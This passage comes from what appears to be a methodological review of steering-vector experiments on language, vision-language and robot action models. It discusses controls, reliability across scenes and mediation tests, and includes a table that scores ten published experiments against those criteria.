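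A vector can pass these controls and still only make one word more likely. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the format of the tool calls. They took their vector from headings that included the word "Code" and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B while the model wrote its actions as structured data without those headings. The vector still removed 63.9% of the tool calls, with almost no change in accuracy. In another test, they gave the tool a heading that didn't contain "Code", and the vector removed 70.3% of the calls. The vector therefore affected more than the word, though they tested only one model, on maths problems.

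For the cup, the experimenter could ask "Is the cup within reach?" and "Is the cup out of reach?" A vector that changes the estimated distance should shift the two answers in opposite directions, while one that promotes "yes" would shift both toward "yes". Robot commands need a similar check, because a vector chosen for a word can also promote action tokens, as one of Häon and colleagues' "slow" vectors did.

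### Reliability across scenes

Steering vectors often depend on the inputs and the format. Makowski and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that found limits in how reliable steering vectors are and how well they generalise. In the tool-use experiments, Chen and colleagues' vector from headings worked on structured data, but their vector from structured data removed only 15.5% of tool calls when the model used headings. In Mistral-Nemo, the search vector had no useful effect on questions that required current information, with 1.20 tool calls per question with steering and 1.19 without.

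Averages can hide this variation. Suppose a "near" vector slows the arm by 4 cm/s in 60 scenes and speeds it up by 2 cm/s in 40. The average is a slowdown of 1.6 cm/s, but the vector has the wrong effect in 40 of the 100 scenes. A count of the cases in which the vector works as intended, like the one Jeong and colleagues report, is more informative.

Evidence of shared control must also show that the two effects vary together from scene to scene. If there is a chain from perception to action, the arm should slow down most in the scenes where the answer about distance changes most, after controlling for starting distance and task. Two unrelated effects could be equally large on average without this relationship. In Zhou's experiment, the changes in total reported damage and in the verdict were only weakly correlated.

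Repeating the experiment on new models is the hardest test, because the result can depend on how a model's parts are connected. A vector that changes both answers and actions in a model with shared layers might change only the answers in a model with a separate action expert.

### How the existing experiments compare

The table scores the main steering experiments. For experiments without a robot, the scores are for the closest equivalent, such as text and images. "Partly" means the researchers ran an incomplete version of the test or got a mixed result, "failed" means the result went against the claim, and "no" means they did not report the test.

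| Experiment and one result | Two sources | One injection | Predicted signs | Removal | Mediation | Controls | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues: up to 7.3 points more accurate on spatial questions | no | no | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Xing and colleagues: story and face vectors with a cosine of 0.25 in Qwen3-VL | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
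| Zeng and colleagues: average recovery of 1.04 from text to images | yes | partly | yes | no | no | partly | yes |
| Zhou: 5.6% of the effect left with the report fixed | no | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Häon and colleagues: 27.7% more hand movement with "fast" than "slow" | no | no | partly | no | no | partly | partly |
| Jin and colleagues: no consistent shift in 10 runs per condition | no | no | failed | no | no | failed | no |
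| Buurmeijer and colleagues: grasps by the base up from 28% to 73% | no | no | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| Jeong and colleagues: intended change in 138 of 140 states | partly | no | yes | no | no | partly | partly |
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*: wrist turned 0.33° against each degree of edit | no | no | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Zlotnikov and colleagues: less than 3% of the effect along the probe's direction | partly | no | failed | failed | partly | partly | yes |

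Some scores require judgement. Zhou gets "partly" for removal because he switched off neurons involved in recognising fear, not the fear direction itself. Zlotnikov and colleagues get "partly" for mediation because they changed the robots' statements, but not while adding a steering vector.

Eight of the ten experiments have no mediation test of any kind, seven have no joint measurement of perception and action under one injection, and seven have no removal test. In robots, the joint measurement has to come first, because an experimenter can't tell whether a vector affects the arm through perception without knowing what the vector did to perception.
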